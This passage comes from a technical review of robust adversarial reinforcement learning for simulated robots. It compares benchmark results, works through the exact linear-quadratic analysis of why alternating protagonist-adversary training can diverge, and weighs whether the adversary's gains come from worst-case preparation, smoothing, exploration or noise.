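The suite removes the difference between DDPG and TD3. Zouitine and colleagues trained five methods with TD3 on five robots, each with three uncertain masses or friction coefficients. Each method had ten runs of five million steps per robot. They rescaled the results so that plain TD3 scores 0 and M2TD3 scores 1:

| Robot | Domain randomization, worst case | Adversarial method, worst case | Domain randomization, average | Adversarial method, average |
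|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant (four legs) | 0.06 | 0.44 | 1.65 | 0.69 |
| Half-cheetah | 1.07 | 0.13 | 2.31 | −1.30 |
| Hopper | 0.86 | 0.50 | 2.08 | −0.99 |
| Humanoid standing up | 0.04 | 0.44 | 1.15 | 0.47 |
| Walker | 0.57 | 0.12 | 1.22 | −0.35 |
| Average of the five | 0.52 | 0.33 | 1.68 | −0.30 |

Domain randomization did better in the worst case on the half-cheetah, hopper and walker, and the adversarial method did better on the ant and humanoid. The paper's discussion reverses these two groups, but its raw returns and rescaled scores both support the grouping given here. Returns varied a lot between runs. The differences on the ant, half-cheetah and walker are more than three times their standard error, which is the typical size of a difference due to chance alone. The differences on the hopper and humanoid could easily be due to chance.

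With the same learner, training against an adversary gave a higher worst-case return than plain TD3 on all five robots. Only the humanoid's improvement is small enough to be noise.

The raw returns make this improvement look less useful. On the half-cheetah, the worst-case return rose from −546 to −212. The task rewards forward movement and penalizes backward movement, so a half-cheetah that stood still would earn about zero, more than either return. On the hopper, the worst-case return rose from 69 to 170, but plain TD3 earned about 3,010 under standard physics in Tanabe and colleagues' experiments. M2TD3 reached only 274, and every method's hopper was close to failing at the hardest settings.

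The adversarial method also had a much lower average return on the half-cheetah, at 207, compared with 2,351 for plain TD3 and 6,170 for domain randomization. Worst-case training can be expected to lower average return somewhat, but this policy's worst-case return wasn't good either.

One possible explanation is that the adversary was too strong. When Zouitine and colleagues also ran each finished protagonist against the adversary it had trained with, the half-cheetah averaged −74, so it had not learned to run even under its training conditions. An adversary that can reset the friction and two masses throughout an episode may make the task impossible, just as one with too high a force limit does.

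The suite also included the noisy version of Tessler and colleagues' method, which blends the adversary's action with the protagonist's. The method's worst-case returns were lower than plain TD3's on all five robots. The adversary could change only the actions, while the tests varied masses and friction, so they measured transfer from one kind of disturbance to another.

Scores from different papers are hard to compare, even on nearly identical tasks. On the ant with three uncertain masses, plain TD3 had a worst-case return of about −100 in both Tanabe and colleagues' experiments and the suite. M2TD3 scored 100 in the first and 2,323 in the second, although Zouitine and colleagues used the original code. The adversarial method scored −2,380 with DDPG and 960 with TD3. Implementation differences this large can outweigh the differences between methods.

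### Can a series of ordinary training runs replace the game?

If training two players together causes these failures, one alternative is to remove the opponent that learns alongside the protagonist. *Solving robust MDPs as a sequence of static RL problems* (Zouitine, Geist and Rachelson, 2024) proposes Incremental Worst-Case Search (IWOCS), which does this but still searches for difficult environments.

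The method builds up a list of environments:

1. Choose a first environment $T_0$ and solve it with any standard reinforcement learning algorithm. This gives $Q^*_{T_0}(s,a)$, the best return available in that environment after taking action $a$ in state $s$.
2. For each state and action, take the lowest value over all environments on the list, $Q_i(s,a) = \min_{j \le i} Q^*_{T_j}(s,a)$. The new policy picks the action with the highest $Q_i$.
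3. Search the uncertainty set for the environment in which this policy earns the least.
4. If the policy earns what $Q_i$ predicted, stop. Otherwise, solve the newly found environment, add it to the list and go back to step 2.

For example, suppose a long stride is worth 100 with a light body and 20 with a heavy one, while a short stride is worth 70 with the light body and 60 with the heavy one. The lowest values are 20 for the long stride and 60 for the short one, so the policy takes the short stride.

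The physics stays fixed during each training run, so the learner never has to adapt to a changing opponent. The search in step 3 is separate, so a designer can use an optimizer for it that handles many local minima. Step 3 can still miss the worst environment, but that error doesn't disrupt a training run in progress.

The theoretical argument starts from a result by Iyengar, which compares an adversary that can change the physics at every step with one that must choose the physics once. The two can do equal harm if the protagonist's policy depends only on the current state and the uncertainty set is "rectangular", meaning that the adversary can choose the transition probabilities for each state and action independently. An uncertain torso mass doesn't satisfy this second condition, because the same mass affects the robot's motion in every state. The equivalence therefore only motivates the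 method for realistic robots.

The method's estimate $Q_i$ can also be too optimistic, because each stored value is correct only if the policy acts perfectly for that environment from the next step on. A policy without information about whether its body is light or heavy cannot do this. Adding environments can only lower $Q_i$, and it cannot fall below the true robust value, so the estimates must converge, but they may settle above that value. The method can also stop too early if the search returns an environment already on the list.

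Zouitine and colleagues report that a neural-network version of IWOCS is competitive with leading robust methods on standard control tasks. This is evidence that a policy can become robust without training two learners against each other at the same time. IWOCS still looks for the most harmful environment in every round, so the result doesn't show that the worst case is unimportant.

### The original force design in a 2026 benchmark

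RobustRLlib, which Chen and colleagues released in October 2026, again uses adversaries that apply forces. It contains 17 robust algorithms and covers 273 test settings, 220 of them in the main comparison. On the hopper, walker and half-cheetah, the adversary applies up to 5 newtons at the same points as in 2017. Chen and colleagues trained one version with TRPO, as in 2017, and one with proximal policy optimization (PPO), using five training runs of two million steps for each version.

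For the three robots with legs, the main tests scale gravity, the body's build or the strength of the motors to between 0.6 and 1.4 times the standard value. The adversary applies forces and changes none of these directly, so the tests measure whether robustness to those forces carries over to different physics, which is the method's claimed benefit.

Chen and colleagues plot the scores of individual methods and tabulate the gains for groups of related methods. They compare each group with two baselines. One is the same learning algorithm without the robust addition, and the other is the average of six standard algorithms. The second comparison also rewards a method for starting from a strong learner. "Online" methods keep interacting with the simulator, while "offline" methods learn from a fixed set of recorded data. The gains are in points on the benchmark's 0-to-100 scale, with 95% intervals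 in brackets:

| Group of methods | Gain over the same learner | Gain over the average standard learner |
|---|---|---|
| Online, changed training environment (adversarial forces, domain randomization) | 6.6 (3.8 to 9.6) | 9.6 (7.3 to 11.8) |
| Online, changed inputs or learning rule | 5.5 (2.8 to 8.3) | 9.5 (7.2 to 11.8) |
| Offline, changed learning rule | 3.8 (0.8 to 6.4) | 2.9 (1.3 to 4.4) |
| Offline, changed training data | −0.1 (−2.7 to 2.1) | 7.6 (4.2 to 11.1) |
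| Offline, learned model of future states | 2.5 (−0.3 to 4.9) | 9.8 (7.9 to 11.7) |

The last row shows how much the choice of learner can matter. All three methods in that group build on the same offline algorithm. They score 9.8 points above the average standard learner but only 2.5 above the algorithm they build on, so most of the apparent gain comes from that algorithm. The same problem affects Tanabe and colleagues' comparison, which uses DDPG for adversarial training and TD3 for domain randomization.

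The first row's 6.6 points are an average over only two methods, robust adversarial reinforcement learning with PPO and domain randomization with soft actor-critic, so the adversary's contribution can't be separated out. The comparison includes a method only if the benchmark also ran its plain learner. This excludes the TRPO version of the adversarial method, which is closest to the original, because plain TRPO isn't among the six standard algorithms.

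Domain randomization also had an advantage in these tests. Its legged robots trained with random changes of up to 10% in gravity, build and motor strength, the same three properties the tests varied. The mildest tests were at the edge of this range and the others went beyond it. A designer who knows which properties may change would have the same advantage in practice. But the tests are weaker evidence about unexpected changes, which were Pinto and colleagues' reason for using an adversary.

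#### Does a method do best against the problem it targets?

Chen and colleagues tested the hopper under separate kinds of disturbance to check whether methods work best against the problems they were designed for. Domain randomization did best when the dynamics changed, as intended, but also when there were delays, which it had not been trained on. A method that trains against altered observations did best with both altered observations and altered actions. Chen and colleagues conclude that the problem a method is meant to address doesn't reliably predict where it will perform best.

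Robust adversarial reinforcement learning targets changes in the dynamics, yet it led none of these four categories, even though the dynamics tests included 60-newton pushes on the torso, similar to the disturbances it trained on. But the winners had other advantages. Domain randomization used soft actor-critic, which reuses past experience, and algorithms that do this generally scored higher than PPO on the legged robots. The method trained on altered observations had about five million training steps instead of two million, as well as a memory of the last 100 steps. The rankings therefore compare entire training setups and don't isolate the effect of each robustness technique.

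Chen and colleagues needed to limit the adversary more in tasks without legged robots. In a car-racing task, the TRPO version started with 300,000 steps of adversary warm-up, the adversary had a 50% chance of applying no force, and the protagonist received five blocks of updates for every one the adversary received. In a maze task, the warm-up lasted 50,000 steps, the chance of no force was 25%, and the ratio was two to one. On the three legged robots, they used none of these measures and gave both players equal numbers of update blocks.

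Chen and colleagues also tested several methods on a simulated humanoid and on a robot arm that opens a drawer, but they left the force adversary out of those experiments. In the benchmark, they tested it only on the three planar legged robots, the maze, car racing and a simple reaching task.

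## What does a linear example with an exact solution show?

In experiments with neural networks, it is hard to tell what the adversary contributes because the learning algorithm and the amount of data also affect the results. A system that can be solved exactly avoids this problem. *On the Stability and Convergence of Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Hu and Başar, 2020) shows that alternating training can fail on one such system, with a single number as its state, even when both players follow exact gradients. The same system shows how the effect of random noise differs from that of a worst-case opponent.

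### The system and its ordinary solution

The state $x$ is the machine's deviation from where it should be. At each step the protagonist picks a command $u$ and the adversary picks a disturbance $w$. The next state is $x' = Ax + Bu + Cw$ with $A = 2.7$, $B = -0.45$ and $C = -0.15$, which gives

$$x' = 2.7x - 0.45u - 0.15w.$$

If neither player acts, the deviation grows 2.7 times at every step. The protagonist tries to minimize, and the adversary to maximize, the sum over all steps of

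$$x^2 + u^2 - 2.0736\,w^2.$$

This is a cost, so it corresponds to a negative reward. The first term penalizes deviation and the second penalizes effort. The third penalizes the adversary for disturbance, with a weight like the $\gamma^2$ of H-infinity control (here $\gamma = 1.44$), and this penalty reduces the protagonist's cost.

Both players use policies proportional to the state, $u = -Kx$ and $w = -Lx$, so each policy is a single number, called a gain. At every step the state is multiplied by

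$$m = 2.7 + 0.45K + 0.15L,$$

and the deviation dies out only if $m$ lies between $-1$ and $1$. Without an adversary ($L = 0$), this requires $K$ between $-8.22$ and $-3.78$. A more negative $K$ means a stronger correction. At $K = -6$ the deviation disappears in one step, and any stronger correction overshoots.

To find the best gain, suppose the protagonist expects a future cost of $S$ for each unit of squared deviation at the next step. It then chooses $u$ to minimize $u^2 + S(2.7x - 0.45u)^2$, and setting the derivative to zero gives

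$$K = -\frac{1.215\,S}{1 + 0.2025\,S}.$$

The total cost from the current state is $Px^2$, where

$$P = 1 + \frac{7.29\,S}{1 + 0.2025\,S}.$$

Without disturbances, the remaining problem is the same at every step, so $S = P$. This gives the quadratic equation $0.2025P^2 - 6.4925P - 1 = 0$, whose positive solution is $P = 32.2$. The ordinary optimal gain is therefore $K = -5.20$.

### Noise leaves the gain alone and an opponent moves it

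Now add a random push $\xi$ at every step, with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$, independent of the state. If the next state would have been $y$, its expected future cost becomes

$$\mathbb{E}\left[S(y + \xi)^2\right] = Sy^2 + S\sigma^2.$$

The extra term doesn't depend on the command, so the best gain is still $-5.20$. The long-run average cost per step is $\sigma^2(1+K^2)/(1-m^2)$, so doubling the variance doubles the cost of every gain and leaves their ranking unchanged.

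A worst-case opponent chooses its push after taking the state into account. It maximizes $P(y - 0.15w)^2 - 2.0736w^2$, and its best choice pushes the state further from zero, in proportion to $y$. The protagonist then faces a higher future cost,

$$S = \frac{P}{1 - 0.01085\,P},$$

where $0.01085$ is $0.15^2/2.0736$. Solving this together with the equation for $P$ gives $P = 34.0$ and $S = 53.8$. The equilibrium gains are $K = -5.4957$ and $L = 0.8834$. To the protagonist, the deviation now seems to grow 2.83 times per step instead of 2.7, so it corrects more strongly.

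These are the costs of the two gains for each unit of initial $x^2$. The worst-case figures subtract the adversary's payments:

| Protagonist's gain | Undisturbed cost | Worst-case cost |
|---|---|---|
| $-5.20$ (ordinary optimum) | 32.2 | 35.5 |
| $-5.4957$ (equilibrium) | 32.9 | 34.0 |

The equilibrium gain has a cost about 2% higher than the ordinary gain without a disturbance and about 4% lower in the worst case. The increase is small because the undisturbed cost is nearly flat around its minimum. The equilibrium gain also tolerates a larger error in the model, keeping the undisturbed system stable up to a growth factor of 3.47, compared with 3.34 for the ordinary gain.

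Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Performance-Robustness Tradeoffs in Adversarially Robust Linear-Quadratic Control*, derived upper and lower bounds on this loss of undisturbed performance for linear systems in general. Both bounds shrink in inverse proportion to the square of the penalty on the adversary when that penalty is high. The example already follows this rule closely, since doubling the penalty moves the equilibrium gain to $-5.35$ and cuts the extra undisturbed cost from 0.68 to 0.17, about a quarter. The bounds also imply that robustness can reduce undisturbed performance much more in systems that are hard to control.

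Lee and colleagues also used a linear model of a Boeing 747's flight to test a robust controller designed for a mixture of random noise and worst-case disturbances. Under zero-mean noise, the ordinary controller did best and the robust one came close. When the mean of the noise drifted slowly up and down, the robust controller beat the ordinary one and two other robust designs. That test had no adversary, but the noise tended to push in the same direction for many steps.

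### When noise does change the best policy

The result for noise depends on the push being independent of the state and the command. Gravell and Summers (2020), in *Robust Learning-Based Control via Bootstrapped Multiplicative Noise*, describe systems in which random changes multiply the state or the command, and there the best gain does depend on the noise. Suppose the growth factor is 2.7 plus a random number with variance $\alpha$, drawn afresh at every step. A larger deviation then brings more noise, which adds $\alpha P$ to the cost:

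$$P = 1 + \alpha P + \frac{7.29\,P}{1 + 0.2025\,P}.$$

With $\alpha = 0.369$, the solution is $P = 53.8$. The protagonist again uses $S = P$, so its best gain is $-5.4957$, the same as with the adversary. Random variation in the growth factor with a standard deviation of 0.61 therefore produces the same controller as this worst-case adversary, even though the protagonist minimizes only average cost.

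Noise in the strength of the command has a different effect, because a stronger command brings more noise. If the coefficient $-0.45$ varies with a standard deviation of 0.1, the best gain becomes $-5.19$, slightly weaker than the ordinary gain. Variation helps prepare a policy for a worst case only if it favors the same kind of correction as the worst case does.

Designing for random variation can also guarantee stability under a fixed modelling error. Gravell, Mohajerin Esfahani and Summers (2020), in *Robust Control Design for Linear Systems via Multiplicative Noise*, proved that if the average squared state decays to zero under noise of variance $\alpha$ in the growth factor, the system stays stable under any constant error up to $\sqrt{m^2 + \alpha} - |m|$. For the gain just found, this guarantees stability for errors up to 0.42, which is cautious because the true limit is 0.77.

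Robots differ from the linear system in other ways that make noise matter. One is that their motors have limited strength. If the command in the example could not exceed 1 in size, no policy could correct a deviation larger than about 0.26 without outside help. A protagonist facing random pushes would have a reason to stay well inside that limit, even if the pushes averaged zero. Ending an episode when the robot falls has a similar effect, because one unlucky push can make the robot lose all its later reward. The exact solution also leaves out learning, so it cannot show whether noise helps a neural network explore or avoid overfitting.

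### A penalized adversary is equivalent to risk aversion

The worst-case gain can also come from purely additive noise if the protagonist cares about more than its average cost. Risk-sensitive control replaces the average with

$$\frac{2}{\beta}\log \mathbb{E}\left[\exp\left(\frac{\beta}{2} \times \text{total cost}\right)\right],$$

divided by the number of steps when the task never ends. The exponential gives extra weight to expensive outcomes, and $\beta > 0$ sets how much. For small $\beta$, Zhang, Hu and Başar (2019), in *Policy Optimization for H₂ Linear Control with H∞ Robustness Guarantee*, show that the objective is approximately the mean of the total cost plus $\beta/4$ times its variance. As $\beta$ approaches zero, it becomes the ordinary average.

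Consider one step in which Gaussian noise $\xi$ of variance $W$ is added to the next state $y$. If the cost from that state on is $P$ per unit of its square, the risk-sensitive cost is

$$\frac{2}{\beta}\log\mathbb{E}\left[e^{\frac{\beta}{2}P(y+\xi)^2}\right] = \frac{P y^2}{1-\beta W P} + \text{constant} = \max_v\left\{P(y+v)^2 - \frac{v^2}{\beta W}\right\} + \text{constant}.$$

The left side contains only random noise, while the right side contains an opponent that chooses a push $v$ and incurs a penalty for it. The two sides agree because the exponential gives more weight to harmful pushes, while the bell curve makes large pushes unlikely, which has the same effect as the opponent's penalty.

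The two problems match in the example if $\beta W = 0.01085$, for instance when the noise variance $W$ is 0.0225 and $\beta = 1/2.0736$. A risk-averse protagonist with no adversary then chooses the gain $-5.4957$. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Derivative-Free Policy Optimization for Linear Risk-Sensitive and Robust Control Design*, state the general result for linear systems with quadratic costs and Gaussian noise. When the parameters match, the risk-averse controller, the controller that limits the effect of disturbances and the protagonist at equilibrium all have the same gain.

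For a risk-averse protagonist, the amount of noise does matter. The solution depends on $\beta$ and $W$ only through their product $\beta W$, so doubling the variance has the same effect as halving the penalty on the adversary. If the product is too large, the objective is no longer finite, because the penalty is too small to limit the harm the corresponding adversary can do. *On the Convergence of the Iterative Linear Exponential Quadratic Gaussian Algorithm* (2019) also shows that the objective can stop being finite in tasks of fixed length.

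Noise and the worst case are therefore less distinct than they seem. In this example, the same random pushes can produce a gain of either $-5.20$ or $-5.4957$, depending on how heavily the protagonist weighs bad outcomes. An experiment that replaces a learned adversary with random disturbances and maximizes average return changes the source of the disturbances and also removes the extra weight that the adversary puts on bad outcomes.

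The equivalence also helps with computation. Zhang, Yang and Wang (2021), in *Provably Efficient Actor-Critic for Risk-Sensitive and Robust Adversarial RL*, wanted a risk-averse policy, but the exponential objective is awkward for policy-gradient methods. They instead trained against a hypothetical adversary and proved that their method converges in the linear case. Their adversary is a way of calculating a risk-averse policy and doesn't have to represent anything that might happen to the machine.

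### How alternating training goes wrong

Zhang, Hu and Başar applied the 2017 scheme of alternating updates to the example. They used natural policy gradients, which rescale each gradient to account for how much the state varies. With no sampling error or neural network, any failure had to come from the game, the starting point or the order of updates.

In the first failure, the protagonist starts at $K = -4.6$. This gain is stable without an adversary, since $m = 0.63$. But if the adversary plays $L$, the cost per unit of initial $x^2$ is

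$$\frac{22.16 - 2.0736L^2}{1 - (0.63 + 0.15L)^2}.$$

This is 36.7 at $L = 0$, 103 at $L = 2$ and 513 at $L = 2.4$, and it grows without limit as $L$ approaches 2.47. The adversary has no best reply, because it can always do more harm by bringing the system closer to instability. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, the adversary's updates moved directly toward the unstable region even with a step size of $10^{-10}$.

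The second failure starts at $K = -6.6$, where the adversary does have a best reply. With this gain, $m = -0.27$, so the state overshoots zero and changes sign at each step. The adversary does the most harm by increasing the overshoot. It finds its best reply, $L = -2.5606$, within 100 updates, and the system remains stable with $m = -0.65$.

The trouble starts when the adversary is frozen and the protagonist updates. The adversary's payment is now $2.0736 \times 2.5606^2 = 13.6$ times $x^2$. The net cost of the state is therefore $1 - 13.6 = -12.6$ per unit of $x^2$, and the protagonist's cost at each step is $(K^2 - 12.6)x^2$. If it uses a weak enough correction, this number is negative, and the protagonist gains by letting the state grow. Its total cost against the frozen adversary falls steadily as the correction weakens:

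| Protagonist's gain $K$ | Total cost against $L = -2.5606$ |
|---|---|
| $-6.6$ | 54.1 |
| $-5$ | 12.5 |
| $-4$ | 4.6 |
| $-3$ | $-53.7$ |
| Approaching $-2.92$ | Falls without limit |

The gradient therefore leads the protagonist past the equilibrium gain and towards instability. Zhang and colleagues found that it reached instability even with tiny steps, if the updates continued for long enough. Once $K$ rises above $-3.78$, the system is unstable without the adversary. The adversary's frozen push, which was harmful when the protagonist overcorrected, now holds back the growing deviation, so the protagonist has learned to depend on it.

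*Global Convergence of Policy Gradient for Sequential Zero-Sum Linear Quadratic Dynamic Games* (Bu, Ratliff and Mesbahi, 2019) describes the general problem that the protagonist's best policy may destabilize the system when the adversary's penalty exceeds the state cost. It also shows that the total cost is finite for some unstable pairs of policies, so a finite cost doesn't prove the system is stable.

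Even at the equilibrium, the net cost of the state is negative, at $1 - 1.62 = -0.62$, but small updates don't lead to instability there. Against the equilibrium adversary, the system becomes unstable at $K = -4.07$, where the cost of effort, $K^2 = 16.6$, far outweighs the 0.62, so the cost rises steeply as the protagonist approaches that limit. However, the guarantee that the protagonist cannot do better than the equilibrium applies only to policies that keep the system stable. With $K = 0$ and the same adversary, the state would grow without bound and the total cost would fall without limit.

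### Robust stability and the double loop

To prevent the first failure, the protagonist must start from a gain against which the adversary has a finite best reply. Zhang and colleagues call this the robust stability condition. In general, the condition requires a matrix equation to have a suitable solution, but a simple calculation is enough to derive it for the example.

To stop the deviation from dying out, the adversary needs a gain of size $(1 - |m|)/0.15$, where $m$ is the multiplier without a disturbance. It then gains $1 + K^2$ per unit of $x^2$ at every step and pays 2.0736 times the square of its own gain. The protagonist's policy is robustly stable if the payment is larger, so that keeping the deviation alive loses the adversary money:

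$$\sqrt{1+K^2} \;<\; 9.6\left(1 - |2.7 + 0.45K|\right).$$

This holds for $K$ between about $-6.66$ and $-4.95$, a much narrower range than the one that is stable without a disturbance. The narrower range includes both the ordinary gain and the equilibrium gain. The condition is equivalent to an H-infinity norm below 1, with the disturbance scaled to account for its penalty. By the small gain theorem, a robustly stable policy therefore also tolerates a range of modelling errors.

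The gain $-4.6$ fails the condition, but $-6.6$ satisfies it and training still went wrong, so a good starting point isn't enough. Zhang and colleagues also changed the order of updates. Their double-loop algorithm repeats two steps:

1. Hold the protagonist fixed and train the adversary until it reaches its best reply.
2. Update the protagonist once, then go back to step 1.

They proved that if the protagonist starts from a robustly stable policy and takes small enough steps, every later policy is robustly stable too, and the sequence converges to the equilibrium. The step size $\eta$ must satisfy

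$$\eta \le \frac{1}{2\,\|R^u + B^\top \tilde{P} B\|},$$

where $R^u$ is the weight on the protagonist's effort and $\tilde{P}$ is the general form of $S$, calculated at the starting policy. In the example, the bound is $1/(2(1 + 0.2025S))$. Starting from $K = -6.6$, where $S = 131$, the largest permitted step is 0.018.

With that step size, the first update moves the protagonist to $K = -5.78$ and reduces its worst-case cost from 54.1 to 35.0. A single update of that size in the failing scheme would have done the same. But at $K = -5.78$ the protagonist no longer overshoots, and the retrained adversary switches from $L = -2.56$ to $L = 0.40$, which pushes the state away from zero without changing the state's sign. The next update moves the protagonist to $K = -5.66$, and later ones approach $-5.4957$, because the adversary keeps responding and the protagonist cannot exploit an outdated push.

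The guaranteed convergence rate is slow. After $N$ protagonist updates, the error bound is proportional to $1/N$, so halving it takes twice as many updates. Convergence can be faster near the equilibrium. Each protagonist update also requires solving for the adversary's best reply, but that converges faster, with the error shrinking by at least a constant factor per adversary update.

In Zhang and colleagues' simulations, schemes that needed less computation, including one with simultaneous updates, often worked when the protagonist started from a robustly stable policy. But some schemes that gave the adversary several updates per cycle still failed. Zhang and colleagues had no theorem explaining which schemes would succeed.

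They also suggested repairing a poor starting policy by having the protagonist adjust its gain to lower the H-infinity norm before adversarial training begins. At $K = -4.6$ the norm is 1.33. Once the norm fell below 1, single alternating updates converged to the equilibrium.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues proved that the double-loop approach still converges in tasks of fixed length when both players estimate their gradients from sampled runs instead of computing them exactly. *An Online Learning Approach for Two-Player Zero-Sum Linear Quadratic Games* (2026) estimates unknown dynamics from data and uses the estimates to compute stabilizing equilibrium policies. Its convergence result requires the data to stay varied enough to identify the dynamics.

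### How far the example applies to robots

The machine-learning conference NeurIPS published both Zhang, Hu and Başar's *On the Stability and Convergence of Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2020) and its reviews. One reviewer objected that systems with linear dynamics throughout are rare in practice, and asked why one would use adversarial learning if the system's equations are known, since classical robust control could solve the problem. Another wrote that engineers almost never use this kind of controller because design requirements are hard to express in a quadratic cost. In its summary of the reviews, the conference nevertheless judged the instabilities a significant finding.

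The objection limits how far the positive results apply. The convergence theorem covers linear policies, quadratic costs and an adversary whose problem can be solved completely, and none of these conditions holds for a walking robot with a neural-network policy. Zhang and colleagues point out that the disturbance can stand for the error from approximating a nonlinear system with a linear one. But the approximation is usually good only near one operating point, and a robot that stumbles may leave that region.

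The failures occurred without neural networks or sampling error, so neither can explain them. But the second failure depends on the protagonist gaining reward when the adversary is penalized for using force. Pinto and colleagues cap the adversary's force instead of penalizing it, so their protagonist cannot earn reward by making the adversary push harder. It can still come to rely on the pushes of an adversary that is held fixed, and the risk grows with the number of updates the protagonist makes before the adversary's next update.

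## Do the gains come from worst-case opposition or from added noise?

The best walker that Pinto and colleagues trained with an adversary earned 5,854 in the nominal environment, and the best one they trained without an adversary earned 5,418. Preparing for the worst case cannot explain this difference. If $\pi_0$ is the policy with the highest nominal return and $\pi^*$ is the maximin policy, then

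$$J(\pi^*, P_0) \le J(\pi_0, P_0),$$

because by definition no policy beats $\pi_0$ in the nominal environment. The linear example had exact solutions, and there the equilibrium gain did cost about 2% more than the ordinary gain when nothing disturbed the system.

An adversarially trained policy can therefore outscore an ordinarily trained one in the nominal environment only if ordinary training did not reach $\pi_0$. Judging by the walker scores, TRPO alone fell at least 436 points short of the achievable score, about 7% of the better score. The adversary somehow helped the learner find a better policy for the undisturbed task. A small part of such a gain could also arise because most learners maximize a discounted return, while papers usually report the undiscounted total.

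Tessler and colleagues also found gains under nominal conditions in most of the tasks they tried. They called this surprising and suggested that their method acts as regularization, which steers the learner away from solutions that fit the details of training too closely.

The same effect can make a policy look robust. Suppose one walker gets a return of 5,400 with its standard body and 2,700 with a heavier one, while another gets 5,800 and 2,900. The second walker would be higher on a graph of return against mass, but it is no less sensitive to mass, because both walkers lose half their return when the body gets heavier.

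### Four possible explanations

An adversary changes training in several ways at once. Under the exploration explanation, the gains arise because it makes the protagonist try things it otherwise wouldn't, which may help it escape a poor gait. For instance, a hopper collects some reward just by staying upright, so a learner might keep standing still until something knocks it off balance.

The adversary may also make the policy smoother, so that small errors in an action do little harm. It adds variety to the data too, since a disturbed robot visits awkward states and learns to recover from them. This differs from exploration, which helps the learner find a better way to do the undisturbed task. Finally, the adversary may do what its designers intended and prepare the protagonist for the disturbances that hurt its performance most.

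| Explanation | Result that would support it |
|---|---|
| Exploration | Ordinary exploration noise, if well tuned, gives the same nominal gain |
| Smoother policy | The gain remains when the adversary affects the learning updates but never acts in the simulator |
| More varied data | Random disturbances that lead to the same states give the same robustness |
| Worst-case preparation | Random disturbances of the same size do worse, especially in tests against a newly trained adversary |

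Smoothing is hard to tell apart from worst-case preparation because both can favor the same action, as a simple example shows. In the noisy version of Tessler and colleagues' method, the robot executes 90% of the protagonist's action plus 10% of the adversary's, with actions between $-1$ and $1$. The adversary can therefore shift the executed action by up to 0.1 in either direction. Suppose the value of an action has two separate peaks. One is narrow, with height 100, and falls by $2000d^2$ at distance $d$ from its top. The other is broad, with height 95, and falls by only $100d^2$. If the protagonist aims at the top of a peak, a worst-case adversary reduces the value to 80 at the narrow peak and 94 at the broad one. If a uniformly random action replaces the adversary's, the average of $d^2$ is one third of its maximum, so the average values are about 93.3 and 94.7. The protagonist does better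 at the broad peak in both cases, although the narrow peak is higher without any disturbance.

| | No disturbance | Random disturbance (average) | Adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow peak | 100 | 93.3 | 80 |
| Broad peak | 95 | 94.7 | 94 |

Both kinds of disturbance push the protagonist toward the broad peak, but the adversary pushes harder. If the narrow peak were half as steep, it would score 96.7 under random disturbances and 90 against the adversary, so only the adversary would make the protagonist move to the broad peak.

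If the values are exact, moving to the broad peak lowers the nominal return by 5 points. But a neural network only estimates these values, and a narrow peak may be an error in the estimate. If the action at the narrow peak is really worth 60, a learner that avoids it gains 35 points of nominal return. This is one way a disturbance can improve the nominal return.

### Separating the adversary's data from its effect on learning

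The experiment by Tessler and colleagues comes closest to isolating the effect of smoothing. They used DDPG for both the noisy version of their method and the probabilistic version, in which the adversary's action replaces the protagonist's at random steps.

They tuned the methods on the hopper, trying five adversary strengths between 0.01 and 0.2, four ratios of protagonist to adversary updates, and three exploration noise settings, including no noise. They trained each configuration five times and tested each final policy without an adversary for 100 episodes on masses not used in training. The baseline was plain DDPG with random noise in the network's parameters, the exploration method that had worked best for it.

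For the probabilistic version, they chose a strength of 0.1 and ten protagonist updates for each adversary update. The noisy version was harder to tune because slight changes in the settings could radically alter its performance. They used the chosen settings on the other robots without further tuning. In most tasks, both versions beat the baseline with and without disturbances. The disturbances were changed masses and random actions that sometimes replaced the policy's own.

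Tuning on the hopper may have favored the adversarial methods on that robot, because they had more settings to choose from than the baseline. That advantage doesn't carry over directly to the other robots. But Tessler and colleagues did not train any agent with random replacement actions, so the improvement could come from any of the four sources.

In a further experiment, Tessler and colleagues removed the exploration noise from their method. On the hopper, the probabilistic version still beat the baseline, which kept its own noise. They conclude that the adversary provides enough exploration by itself. This is plausible, since the adversary takes over at unpredictable moments, but random actions at the same moments might have explored just as well.

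In the second experiment, the protagonist acted alone in the simulator, and the adversary affected only the learning updates. DDPG allows this because it can learn about one policy from data that another policy produced. The noisy version kept its improvement, and adding the adversary's disturbances to the data only made training a little more stable. The probabilistic version improved only when the adversary also acted in the simulator.

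For the noisy version, this result counts against exploration and varied data as the main source of the gain, because the protagonist collected its data undisturbed. The result supports smoothing, but preparation for the worst case could also explain the gain, since the update still makes the protagonist choose actions that work when blended with the adversary's. The noisy adversary also adds no randomness, because a blend of two deterministic policies is itself deterministic. Any randomness in the data has to come from separate exploration noise.

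The two versions may differ because of what the critic, the network that estimates the value of actions, has to learn. With a strength of 0.1, the noisy adversary shifts an action by at most 0.2 on a scale from $-1$ to $1$, and ordinary exploration noise already produces such shifts. In the probabilistic version, the critic must estimate the value of the adversary's own action, which may be far from anything the protagonist does. If that action never appears in the data, the estimate may be poor. Tessler and colleagues didn't test this explanation. If it is right, the probabilistic version needs the adversary's data to model the adversary, not because varied data makes the protagonist robust.

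#### A stronger adversary made things worse

If worst-case preparation were the main source of the gains, an adversary closer to its best reply should help. Tessler and colleagues tested this by reversing the update ratio, updating the adversary several times for each protagonist update. Under their theory, this reversal should make no difference to the probabilistic version, but performance fell.

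They offer two possible reasons. First, total training time stayed the same, so the protagonist had fewer updates. Second, the faster adversary may have driven the protagonist to a poor solution early. The first reason would apply to any method that takes updates away from the protagonist, so the experiment is weak evidence against worst-case preparation. A fairer test would give the adversary extra updates without reducing the protagonist's.

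The probabilistic version also did worse than plain DDPG on the inverted pendulum. Tessler and colleagues suggest that settings chosen for the hopper didn't suit this task, or that the adversary was strong enough to make balancing impossible. They didn't report a run that replaced actions at random at the same rate. If the pendulum had stayed balanced in such a run, we could conclude that the adversary's choice of action caused the failure.

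If the smoothing explanation is right, a smoothing adversary should help TD3 less than it helps DDPG, TD3's predecessor. TD3 already smooths its estimated values by adding small random errors to the actions it uses when updating the critic. This fits the noisy version's poor results in Zouitine and colleagues' TD3 benchmark, though those results may also be due to the tests varying three physical parameters at once.

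### Noise in the parameters, with no adversary

If noise or smoothing is enough to produce the gains, the adversary should be unnecessary. Kamalaruban, Huang and colleagues (2020) trained without one in an appendix to *Robust Reinforcement Learning via Adversarial training with Langevin Dynamics*, a paper about improving adversarial training.

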